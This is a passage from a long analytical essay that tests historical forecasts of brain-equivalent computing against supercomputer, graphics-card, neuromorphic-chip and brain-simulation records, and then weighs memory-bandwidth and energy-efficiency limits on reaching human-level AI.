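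Bostrom's date for the software was 2012, which he called "a wild guess". He thought neuroscientists might by then understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a neural network's parameters, could do the job, because it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and he expected neuroscience to supply a better rule. Today's language models have billions of parameters and still learn by backpropagation. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI had followed. By 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

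In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer to have it by 2020. His hardware target was 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected effective software by the mid-2020s and, by the end of the 2020s, computers that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and cannot tell it from a person.

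The well-known date of 2020 is the most optimistic of several in the book. Kurzweil's price chart showed $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second only in 2025. He brought the date forward by arguing that specialised chips could do repetitive work a thousand times more cheaply, and that people could also use the idle computers on the Internet. In an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he fitted a formula to twentieth-century prices and got 2023. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the formula is:

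S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Because the year appears in an exponent inside another exponent, the rate of growth also increases. The formula gives about 10¹⁵ for 2020, 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 10¹⁷ for 2026, a tenfold gain every three years, with faster gains after that. According to the publisher's summary of a later book, Kurzweil still expects AI to exceed human levels by the end of this decade.

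### The view that computers were already fast enough

Moravec recalled that his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, joked that human-level AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins but not better computers. In 2009, some researchers similarly thought that existing hardware was sufficient and that only methods and funding were missing. They included Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning at the University of Tennessee, and J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about AI and nanotechnology. Arel considered adult-level AI possible by 2019. IBM researchers expected a supercomputer to simulate a human-sized brain by the same year.

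Arel made the date depend on methods and money, so the fact that no machine had an adult's general abilities in 2019 does not refute his view of hardware. A better test is what the computers of 2009 could have done with methods found later. The fastest of them, Jaguar, ran at 1.76×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, the estimated 5×10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 would have taken about 9,000 years. A method that needs far less computation may exist, since people learn from far less data. But anyone who says the hardware of 2009 was sufficient is assuming such a method, which nobody has yet found.

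### How the hardware forecasts turned out

TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator reached 3.6×10¹³ FLOP/s on this test. It passed Moravec's estimate from the 1980s eight years before 2010, when he had forecast that a supercomputer would do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later used that forecast to criticise this way of predicting when AI will arrive.

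According to the list *Fastest supercomputer by year*, BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005 and the K computer passed 10¹⁶ in 2011. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) lists Roadrunner at 1.026×10¹⁵. Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. The table's figures for $1,000 of hardware are for graphics cards, which offer the most arithmetic for the money. The lower figure in each range is for 32-bit numbers and the higher one for 16-bit numbers.

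| Milestone, in operations per second | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 (Bostrom), by about 2008 (Moravec) | 2005 |
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁵ | none | 2008 |
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁶ | by 2010 (Kurzweil) | 2011 |
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁷ | 2015 or 2024 (Bostrom) | 2018 |
| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s (Moravec) | 3×10¹³ to 1.2×10¹⁴ in 2020; 6×10¹³ to 2.3×10¹⁴ in 2026 |
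| 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | about 2020, or 2023 (Kurzweil) | not reached by 2026 |

The supercomputer forecasts were very accurate. From the end of 1997 to Summit in June 2018, the top speed doubled about every 15 months, midway between the two rates Bostrom had used. Moore's law explains only part of this growth. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they would have grown about 1,200-fold in that time, whereas the top speed grew 80,000-fold. Some of the rest came from larger budgets. In 1998 Bostrom noted an order for an $85 million machine, IBM's ASCI White, which reached 7.2×10¹² floating-point operations per second in 2001. Fugaku was about 55,000 times faster in 2020, but it cost about $1 billion, twelve times as much, so speed per dollar rose about 4,700-fold.

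The forecasts for cheap machines were less accurate. Nvidia's RTX 3080, launched in 2020 at $699, has a peak of 3×10¹³ operations per second with 32-bit numbers. The RTX 5080, launched in 2025 at $999, has 5.6×10¹³. At list prices, a dollar bought only about a third more speed after more than four years. Moravec's milestone is within reach on some ways of counting, but Kurzweil's is not, and his formula's 10¹⁷ for 2026 is nearly 500 times too high, even against the 16-bit figure. If cheap cards improved by 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, they would need nine or ten more years to reach 10¹⁶ with 16-bit numbers.

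### Which operations count

A computer's speed depends partly on how precise its numbers are. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), the Frontier supercomputer had a theoretical peak of 1.6×10¹⁸ FLOP/s and achieved 1.1×10¹⁸ on the standard test, which uses 64-bit numbers. It achieved 6.86×10¹⁸ on a test that allows less precise numbers for much of the work. Less precise numbers take fewer transistors to multiply and less time to move. A 16-bit number keeps about three decimal digits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia advertises 1.8×10¹⁵ operations per second for the RTX 5080 with 4-bit numbers, assuming that the card can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The $999 card can therefore fall short of Moravec's 10¹⁴ or reach 18 times that figure, depending on the kind of operation.

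Moravec instead counted the general instructions of an ordinary program. His examples of one instruction were adding two ten-digit numbers and storing the result in a chosen place in memory. A graphics card reaches its peak speed only when it does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, but each step in an ordinary program often depends on the result of the one before. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each running at 4.5 billion cycles per second and completing five instructions per cycle, performs 3.6×10¹¹ instructions per second, roughly 1/300 of what he thought a brain required.

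Moravec distinguished specialised speed from general speed. He rated the chess computer Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when it played chess but at only a thousand MIPS for anything else. Which measure is fair depends on the method used to estimate the brain's speed. Graphics cards are well suited to detecting edges in an image, which means repeating the same simple arithmetic at every point, and to adding up signals at synapses. Bostrom gave each of those signals only 5 bits, so low-precision arithmetic may be a reasonable match for his estimate, but it is a poorer match for a brain that does many different things in sequence.

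Memory is a larger problem for the claim that $1,000 now buys brain-equivalent hardware. Moravec thought that matching a brain would take 10¹⁴ bytes of memory as well as 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The RTX 5080 has 1.6×10¹⁰ bytes, about 1/6,000 as much.

### Fast computers before capable ones

Language models that could converse on almost any subject and write working programs reached the general public in late 2022. The fastest supercomputer had overtaken the brain in operations per second 17 years earlier if a brain performs 10¹⁴, or four years earlier if it performs 10¹⁷. These models still fell well short of human-level intelligence, so the delay between matching the brain's speed and building a human-level machine is longer than either figure.

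*Hardware alone* implies no gap. Grace pointed out in 2015 that if people could be sure they had passed human-level hardware uneventfully, they could rule out that hardware matters overwhelmingly more than anything else. If the lower estimates of the brain's computing power are right, researchers could already afford to test the idea by then, even though supercomputers spent their time on physics, as Moravec had said they would. At the prices Grace found, renting Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second cost about $3 an hour in 2015, which any university could afford. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ cost about $1,000 an hour, which a large company could afford for short experiments. Defenders of *hardware alone* can say that researchers have had little chance to test it only if they think the brain does far more than 10¹⁷ operations per second.

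The record gives more support to *hardware sets the date*. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", and capable systems did appear in the decade for which he had forecast cheap brain-equivalent machines. But the agreement was partly luck, because two of his assumptions pushed the date in opposite directions. He assumed that an artificial brain would make economic sense only at $1,000, which made the forecast later. Grace objected that a machine able to replace a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million. With that threshold, Moravec's method would have given a date more than a decade earlier, which would have been wrong. He also left out the computation needed for training, which made the forecast earlier. To train Grok 4 in 100 days, a computer would have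 to sustain about 6×10¹⁹ operations per second, nearly 600,000 times his figure for the brain.

Moravec was not as lucky with his shorter-term forecasts. In 2008 he predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with the mental power of a lizard, would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He put the necessary speed at 20,000 MIPS, and a few desktop computers already had 50,000. The robots did not appear by 2010, even though the computing power was available. Moravec had said that his assumption would fail if some animal or human skill eluded robots even after they had enough power to match the whole brain. One missed date for a lizard's skills is much weaker evidence than that, but it does show that having enough computing speed for an ability does not guarantee the ability.

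The claim that hardware is necessary but not sufficient is compatible with any delay between adequate hardware and capable systems, so the delay alone is little evidence for or against it. The more useful evidence is that capable systems appeared only after their builders had far more computing power than most estimates of the brain require. One explanation is that the forecasters chose the wrong threshold, and that the computing a system needs to learn matters more than the computing it needs to run. In 2018, Summit became the first supercomputer that could have performed thirty years of a brain's operations, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, in about three months. The first widely used conversational models followed four years later. But Summit was also the first to pass 10¹⁷ operations per second, Bostrom's upper estimate for running a brain, so the dates are not enough to determine which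 threshold was right.

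## Brain-scale chips and simulations

Engineers can compare a computer with a brain by counting operations, or they can build or simulate a network with as many neurons and synapses as a brain has and see what it does. Some have built neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, while others have written simulations for ordinary supercomputers. The simulations passed the human brain's number of neurons in 2012, but the largest neuromorphic machines still have far fewer.

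### How a neuromorphic chip works

A neuromorphic chip has many small cores instead of a processor with a separate memory. Each core stores the data for its own neurons beside the circuits that use that data. A core of IBM's TrueNorth chip runs about 250 neurons and stores the strengths of about 60,000 synapses.

For each neuron, the core keeps a running total that represents a cell's electrical charge. When a spike arrives, the core looks up the strength of every synapse the spike reaches and adds each strength to the total of the neuron that synapse feeds. Some strengths are negative, so some spikes make a neuron less likely to fire. The total also leaks away over time. When it passes a threshold, the neuron fires, meaning the core resets the total and sends a short message to the cores that hold the receiving neurons. For example, if the threshold is 10 and two spikes arrive together through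 synapses of strengths 6 and 5, the total reaches 11 and the neuron fires. If the first 6 has leaked down to 3 before the second spike arrives, the total reaches only 8 and the neuron does not fire. Engineers call this model a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester explained that neuromorphic systems save energy by putting their processors to sleep until a spike arrives, and by keeping memory close to the processors so that moving data takes less energy. The savings can be large because real neurons fire rarely. But the design restricts which algorithms a chip can run, and Rhodes's research includes looking for algorithms that suit it.

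Such a network learns by changing the strengths of its synapses. Some chips do this themselves, using the timing of spikes. TrueNorth could not, so its users had to work out the strengths beforehand and load them.

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology introduced the word "neuromorphic" in 1990. "Neuromorphic computing people got steamrolled for decades", Todd Hylton told Communications of the ACM, because ordinary chips kept improving under Moore's law. Interest in neuromorphic chips grew when that improvement seemed to be ending.

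### The SyNAPSE programme

In 2008 Hylton set up the SyNAPSE programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Scientific American's *A Chip that Thinks Like a Brain* described the goal as a processor with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would fit into two litres and draw about a kilowatt. That is roughly a tenth of the neurons in a human brain, but about as many synapses as the lower estimates for one. The first chips, in 2011, had 256 neurons each and could beat visitors at the video game Pong or navigate a simple maze.

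The IBM group that made them, led by Dharmendra Modha, also simulated large networks on supercomputers. In 2009 it used 147,456 processors to simulate about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, or 4.5% of the human cortex. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* compared this network to the cortex of a cat. *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (Fischetti, 2011) reported that IBM expected to need a supercomputer with 880,000 processors to simulate the whole human cortex, and hoped to do so by 2019.

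IBM had more than enough processors seven years early. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on almost 1.6 million processor cores of the Sequoia supercomputer. The network had about six times as many neurons as a human brain, but each had only about 260 synapses, whereas a human neuron has thousands. The run covered half a simulated second and took about 13 minutes, which is 1,542 times slower than real time.

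The TrueNorth chip followed in 2014. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, Modha (2014) reported that it had one million neurons and 256 million synapses, contained 5.4 billion transistors, and used only 70 milliwatts. DARPA (2014) reported that the chip needed about a hundredth of the energy of conventional systems on pattern recognition tests.

Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would supply 10 billion neurons and, at 70 milliwatts each, draw 700 watts, within the programme's one-kilowatt budget. But 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 chips, which would draw 27 kilowatts even without the equipment to connect and cool them. Modha's plan for a rack of 4,096 chips allowed about 4 kilowatts, or nearly a watt per chip. At that rate, the full target would have needed 95 racks and 380 kilowatts. The two-litre volume target was even further out of reach. The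 power density Modha gave implies that each chip covers about 3.5 square centimetres, so 390,000 of them would fit in two litres only if each was about 0.015 millimetres thick, with nothing in between.

To close this gap, one chip would have needed 390,000 times as many transistors, which takes between 18 and 19 doublings. With Moore's law doubling the count every two years, a single chip would not have been able to hold all 100 trillion synapses until about 2051.

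By August 2014 IBM had built a system with 16 million neurons. *Archives for 2019* (Modha, 2019) describes its largest system, which joined 64 chips and had 64 million neurons and about 16 billion synapses. That is 0.6% of SyNAPSE's target for neurons and 0.016% of its target for synapses. IBM and its partners used the TrueNorth design to classify images and sounds, recognise written characters and steer robots, tasks that conventional computers can also do.

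A second SyNAPSE team, at HRL Laboratories in California, concentrated on learning. Its chips adjusted their synapses according to the timing of spikes, and a simulated version discovered new features in images without supervision. HRL's team worked on a much smaller scale. DARPA challenged it to train a chip with 576 neurons and 73,000 synapses to navigate a flying vehicle the size of a hummingbird.

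### European projects and Intel

The Blue Brain Project, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram in Switzerland, started from biological detail. Kruglinski (2005), in *Big Blue to Build a Brain*, described its first goal as a model of one column of a rat's cortex, about 10,000 cells, on an IBM computer that could perform 22 trillion operations per second. That is about 2 billion operations per second per cell. If every neuron in a human brain needed as much, a full model would require about 2×10²⁰ operations per second, far above most of the estimates for matching a brain's abilities. Markram said in a 2009 talk that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons.

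Markram also helped to launch the Human Brain Project, on which the European Union and its partners planned to spend a billion euros. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and paid for two kinds of neuromorphic computer, but it did not produce a working model of a human brain. One of them, BrainScaleS at the University of Heidelberg, uses partly analogue circuits that run thousands of times faster than real neurons, so researchers can watch slow processes such as learning. Its leader, Karlheinz Meier, said it could simulate a day in ten seconds. The machine was planned to have only four million neurons.

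SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, connects a million simple digital processors of the type found in mobile phones. Its designer, Steve Furber, told Scientific American that even this many could "only approach 1 percent of the scale of the human brain", and only with many simplifying assumptions. Its uses included controlling a small robot that navigated by camera. A successor, SpiNNaker2, simulates about 1,000 neurons on each processor core. In 2024, according to eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*, the company SpiNNcloud was building a machine in Dresden for up to 5 billion neurons and offering customers one twice as large, both able to update every neuron once a millisecond. The larger version has as many neurons as SyNAPSE wanted, but it fills 16 racks, whereas SyNAPSE aimed for two litres.

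Samuel Moore's 2019 article *Intel's Neuromorphic System Hits 8 Million Neurons, 100 Million Coming by 2020* described a machine with 64 of Intel's Loihi chips. Researchers at Cornell University had programmed Loihi with a model of the brain's system for smell, and it learned to recognise a new scent from a single exposure without losing the ones it already knew, whereas ordinary neural networks tend to forget old material when they train only on new examples. Other researchers used Loihi to play table football, where fast reactions help. A 768-chip system followed in 2020, according to ZDNET's *Intel's Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons*.

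Intel's largest machine, Hala Point, dates from 2024. Intel states that its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips have 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, draw at most 2,600 watts, and can run a network of that size 20 times faster than a brain. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such machines and 2 megawatts. A Loihi 2 chip has about as many neurons as TrueNorth had ten years earlier, and fewer than half as many synapses. However, it is a much smaller chip, and its synapses are more precise and can change strength as it runs.

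China's Darwin Monkey has since surpassed it in number of neurons. Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports 960 chips with up to 2.35 million neurons each, or 2.26 billion in all, using about 2,000 watts. That is under 3% of the neurons in a human brain, and the shortage of synapses is worse. In Quartz's *Why we're a long way from computers that really work*, Markus Diesmann, who simulates large networks of neurons, said that a transistor typically has three connections while a neuron can have 10,000, and that he knew of no chip technology that could represent so many wires.

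### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

A supercomputer avoids the wiring problem by storing the connections as numbers in memory, but looking them up and sending messages between processors takes time. The largest runs compare as follows.

| Computer | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia (IBM) | 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 26 minutes |
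| K computer (Japan) | 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
| Cluster of 14,012 graphics processors (China) | 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |
| LineShine (China) | 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported |

The run by Diesmann's team on the K computer needed 24 bytes of memory per synapse, or about 250 trillion bytes altogether, according to Futurism's *For one second a supercomputer mimicked the human brain*. Memory also limited the Chinese run of 2022. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), each graphics processor's memory was the main limit on how many neurons it could hold. The simulation took 65 seconds per simulated second when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a simulation of the same size, acknowledges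 that no existing technology could run a nearly complete and realistic human brain faster than real time.

The 2022 run was 24 times faster than IBM's 2012 run but had about a third as many synapses, so it simulated about eight times as much synaptic activity per second of computing. At that pace, gaining the remaining factor of 65 would take another twenty years. The comparison is rough because the two simulations used different neuron models, and a better program can help as much as a faster machine.

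*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest simulation so far with a human brain's number of neurons and realistic anatomy. It divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly it connects to the others. The program chose the strength and delay of each connection at random within those limits. It ran on 18,432 of LineShine's computing nodes and sustained 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 24 times the central guess of 10¹⁵ for matching a brain's performance. This was about 1% of the nodes' peak speed, because the program spends much of its time fetching scattered data from memory.

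CerebroSim doesn't have to store its connections, because they are random and never change. It keeps a short recipe for each group of connections, and when a neuron fires, it feeds the same starting number into a random-number generator, which recreates the same connections. In a test simulation of a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use by 78%. The method would not work for a brain that had learned something, because no short recipe could reproduce the synapse strengths it had learned.

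Feng and colleagues compared simulations of a normal brain at rest and one with epilepsy. Neurons fired steadily in the normal brain and in irregular clusters in the epileptic one. Neither simulation performed a task. *CORTEX* (2024), which describes an earlier simulator on the Fugaku supercomputer, sets a stricter standard for whole-brain simulations, requiring them to include changes in synapses. Feng and colleagues left these changes out because biologists do not yet know enough about them to set their values for a whole brain.

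Other researchers use similar computing power to simulate fewer neurons in more detail. A 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on Fugaku at an estimated 7.3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 800 million operations per second per neuron, compared with fewer than 300,000 in CerebroSim. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* suggests using the model to study how seizures spread or how brain waves affect attention.

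### What the builders were trying to do

None of these teams expected size to make its machine intelligent. "Let's be clear: we have not built the brain, or any brain", Modha wrote when he announced TrueNorth. He described it as a computer inspired by the brain and hoped it would bring fast, low-power recognition of sights and sounds to phones, cars and robots. Wong and colleagues wrote in their account of the 2012 run that they had simplified neurons and synapses for engineering purposes and had not made a realistic simulation of a human brain. Modha (2012) listed the simulator's uses, which included checking TrueNorth's design before the chip existed and estimating its power consumption.

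DARPA wanted a chip that could handle difficult problems of perception and control with much less energy. Intel built Hala Point to make AI more efficient and says it did not intend the machine to model brains. The European teams were more interested in the brain itself. Furber told Communications of the ACM that Europeans thought the field was held back by not knowing the brain's basic principles, whereas Americans were content to build small units and look for applications. Some neuroscientists doubted that size would help even with understanding the brain. Anne Churchland, who studies how brains combine sight and hearing, said that she could simulate the networks she needed with a few hundred thousand neurons and did not see what 70 billion would add.

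### Why activity is not intelligence

The runs on Sequoia and LineShine come closest to directly testing whether hardware alone is enough. Both simulated at least as many neurons as a human brain has, and roughly as many synapses as the lower estimates. IBM's network also had 77 regions, with connections between them modelled on a monkey's brain. Both runs produced only patterns of spikes, so a large number of neurons in a roughly brain-like layout is evidently not intelligent on its own.

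This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the networks had no chance to learn. Their synapses were fixed, and IBM's run covered only half a second. A human baby also starts with little knowledge and acquires it over years. Even if the simulations had included a learning rule, ten simulated years would have taken about 15,000 years on Sequoia and 650 years on the graphics processors. A defender of *hardware alone* could therefore say that nobody has yet given a brain-sized network enough time. But that network would still need a learning rule, and Feng and colleagues left one out for lack of biological knowledge, not computing power. The young Moravec could also object to this evidence because the brute force he had in mind in 1976 came from programs that someone had written to solve problems, not from randomly connected neurons.

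Smaller simulations suggest that the pattern of connections matters more than their number. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reviews several, including BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of part of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated body, and Shiu and colleagues' model of a fruit fly's brain. The fly model has only about 125,000 very simple neurons, but their connections come from a map of a real fly's brain. It correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to the taste of sugar and that make a fly start to feed. CerebroSim has almost 700,000 times as many neurons but cannot do anything comparable, because its individual connections are random.

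The same is true of the neural networks in ordinary AI. A language model with random parameters runs at the same speed on the same chips as a trained one, but it produces only a jumble of tokens. Hardware still matters for language models, because training them takes enormous amounts of computation. For the same reason, the brain simulations do not refute the claim that *hardware sets the date*. Under that claim, machines must be fast enough for researchers to discover and test methods, which usually takes many attempts. Researchers can make very few attempts with a simulation that occupies most of a supercomputer and runs 65 times slower than a brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* similarly notes that large spiking models take too much computation for researchers to run them repeatedly with different settings.

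The simulations are also consistent with the claim that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, which predicts that a brain-sized network without the right connections will do nothing useful. They are relevant to the choice between Hertling's two routes, copying the brain and inventing other techniques. Copying has so far produced models of disease and of a fly's feeding, while the systems that can converse and write programs came from engineers who borrowed little from the brain beyond the general idea of a neural network. Some builders of brain-inspired hardware have since turned to large language models. SpiNNcloud advertises that its machines can run parts of them, and Modha's more recent work at IBM includes NorthPole, a system that runs them with less energy.

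## Whether present computers are too inefficient

Massimiliano Versace and Ben Chandler of Boston University, who wrote software for a brain-inspired machine under the SyNAPSE programme, said in IEEE Spectrum in 2010 that researchers had long suspected that real artificial intelligence could not run on traditional hardware. They blamed its rigid logic and the distance between its memory and its processor. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a conventional machine would need far more to imitate a brain neuron by neuron. That could mean that the task is impossible for such machines, or only that it would take a lot of energy.

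### Why moving a number costs more than multiplying it

Conventional computers lose time and energy in moving data, a problem called the von Neumann bottleneck after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described their design in 1945. Much of the energy goes into charging and discharging wires, so moving data farther takes more. In widely used estimates from 2014, Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, found that multiplying two 32-bit numbers took 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching data from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, 350 to 700 times as much. Newer memory sits beside the processor in the same package and needs perhaps a quarter of the energy per fetch, still far more than the arithmetic. *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap by 30 researchers from universities and technology companies, says that computers now spend more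 energy on moving data than on computing with it (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026).

Putting more memory on the chip itself helps only up to a point. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers gives the example of caches, the small memories inside a processor. Larger caches use the same technology as smaller ones but are slower, because their contents are further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. He says memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He thinks engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but that it would be useless because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

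Suppose, for example, that a language model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip introduced in 2024. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 100 billion bytes and perform about 200 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The memory delivers 8×10¹² bytes per second, so the reading takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic units can perform 4.5×10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so they finish the arithmetic in about 0.04 milliseconds and are idle more than 99% of the time.

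The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token, so with about 280 users the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Training benefits in the same way, because it processes many tokens together. A conventional chip is therefore more efficient when it runs hundreds of copies of the same mind than when it runs only one. A brain doesn't need to share the work this way, because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it.

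### Why smaller transistors stopped saving so much power

Until about 2005, shrinking transistors made up for this waste. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out why in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the voltage, and f is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers make every dimension 0.7 times as large and lower the voltage in proportion. C falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to about half, while f can rise by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many fit in the same area. The chip therefore draws no more power than before, although it has twice as many transistors and each one is 1.4 times as fast. This pattern is known as Dennard scaling.

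Dennard scaling ended because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages transistors no longer switch off completely, and billions of them leak current even when idle. If voltage and clock frequency stay the same, shrinking a transistor reduces its power only to 0.7 times what it was, so twice as many transistors draw 1.4 times as much power. Chip makers largely stopped raising clock speeds and looked for savings elsewhere. Graphics processors, for example, fetch one instruction and apply it to many numbers, so they spend less energy on fetching per operation. Shorter numbers also save energy. In Horowitz's figures, a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules, less than a third of the energy of a 32-bit one.

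The laws of physics allow far more efficient computers than present ones. Landauer's principle puts the minimum heat for erasing one bit at kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A B200 uses about 4×10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, or 150 million times the minimum for one bit. A circuit that multiplies has roughly a thousand logic gates, each of which discards about a bit, so a realistic minimum for the operation is about a thousand times higher, and chips still use around 100,000 times that amount.

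Brains are not close to Landauer's limit either. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, points out that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, although moving a signal in principle requires no erasure. A typical spike in the cortex releases at least as much heat as the limit requires for erasing ten billion bits, and he doubts that it does anything like that much computation. The limit therefore does not explain why brains use less energy than computers or prevent computers from catching up.

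### Brains and chips per joule

The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so dividing an estimate of its operations per second by 20 gives its operations per joule. An estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for example, gives 5×10¹³ per joule. The B200 performs up to 2.25×10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts, which is 2.25×10¹² per joule, and four times as many with 4-bit numbers.

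| Estimate of the brain's operations per second | Brain's operations per joule | Brain's advantage over a B200, 16-bit | Brain's advantage over a B200, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 5×10¹² | 2.2× | 0.6× |
| 10¹⁵ | 5×10¹³ | 22× | 5.6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 5×10¹⁵ | 2,200× | 560× |

Chips are already about as efficient as brains if Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ is right, but decades behind if 10¹⁷ is. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 performed 1.25×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second on 300 watts, so efficiency rose 5.4-fold in the seven years to the B200. At that pace, chips would close a 22-fold gap in 13 years and a 2,200-fold gap in 32. The real gaps are several times wider than those in the table, because chips rarely run at their peak speed and the rest of the server nearly doubles the power used.

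The difference is much larger for learning. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years (20 watts for 175,000 hours). Chen and colleagues estimate that a single training run for a leading model uses millions of kilowatt-hours, and each million is as much as 285 brains use in twenty years. The largest runs use far more. Grok 4's training took an estimated 5×10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 700 watts each and 30% of their peak speed, would use about 330 million kilowatt-hours to perform that many, more than 90,000 times as much as a brain uses in twenty years.

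Inefficient chips account for only part of this ratio. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 6×10²³ in twenty years, and Grok 4's training took 800 times as many operations and used 120 times as much energy for each one. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ per second, training took only 8 times as many operations but used 12,000 times as much energy for each. The ratio is therefore due mainly to the hardware if the high estimates of the brain's computing power are right, and mainly to the way the models learn if the low ones are.

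At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $33 million, which several companies can afford. They would pay this only once, no matter how many copies of the model they run.

### Whether one gaming computer is enough

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks ordinary hardware is already sufficient. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level machine at human speed. He defines human level as the ability to do science as well as von Neumann did. His estimate assumes that researchers already know how to build such a machine and have spent about three years making it more efficient. It does not cover the computation needed for training.

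He started from Carlsmith's count of signals at synapses, which he narrowed to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second, and allowed one operation for each. He then argued that software could use the brain's methods without simulating its cells, which might reduce the computation needed by another factor of 100, though he admitted he had no justification for that number. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, and the card performs 8.3×10¹³. He uses the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, as an illustration. A program that copied its circuits almost perfectly needed a computer with a thousand times its clock speed, but less exact programs had run the same games well on cheap computers in the 1990s.

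The von Neumann bottleneck is the main problem for this argument, because the card can read only 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. Byrnes answered that a brain may hold no more than 10 gigabytes of knowledge, which the card could read a hundred times a second. He estimated that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to roughly a gigabyte. In 2024 he raised the total to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold that total. He did not change his probabilities, partly because a person uses only a small part of what they know at any one moment.

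Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, objected in the comments that a circuit can store its knowledge compactly or use it efficiently, but not both. In his view, the brain spreads its knowledge over 10¹⁴ synapses so that each thought needs only a few of them. Graphics cards running one such brain would have to fetch about a byte for every signal, so 10¹⁴ signals per second would take a hundred cards. Multiplying whole blocks of numbers instead, which the cards do best, would raise the work to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because most of the numbers would be zeros for connections that don't exist.

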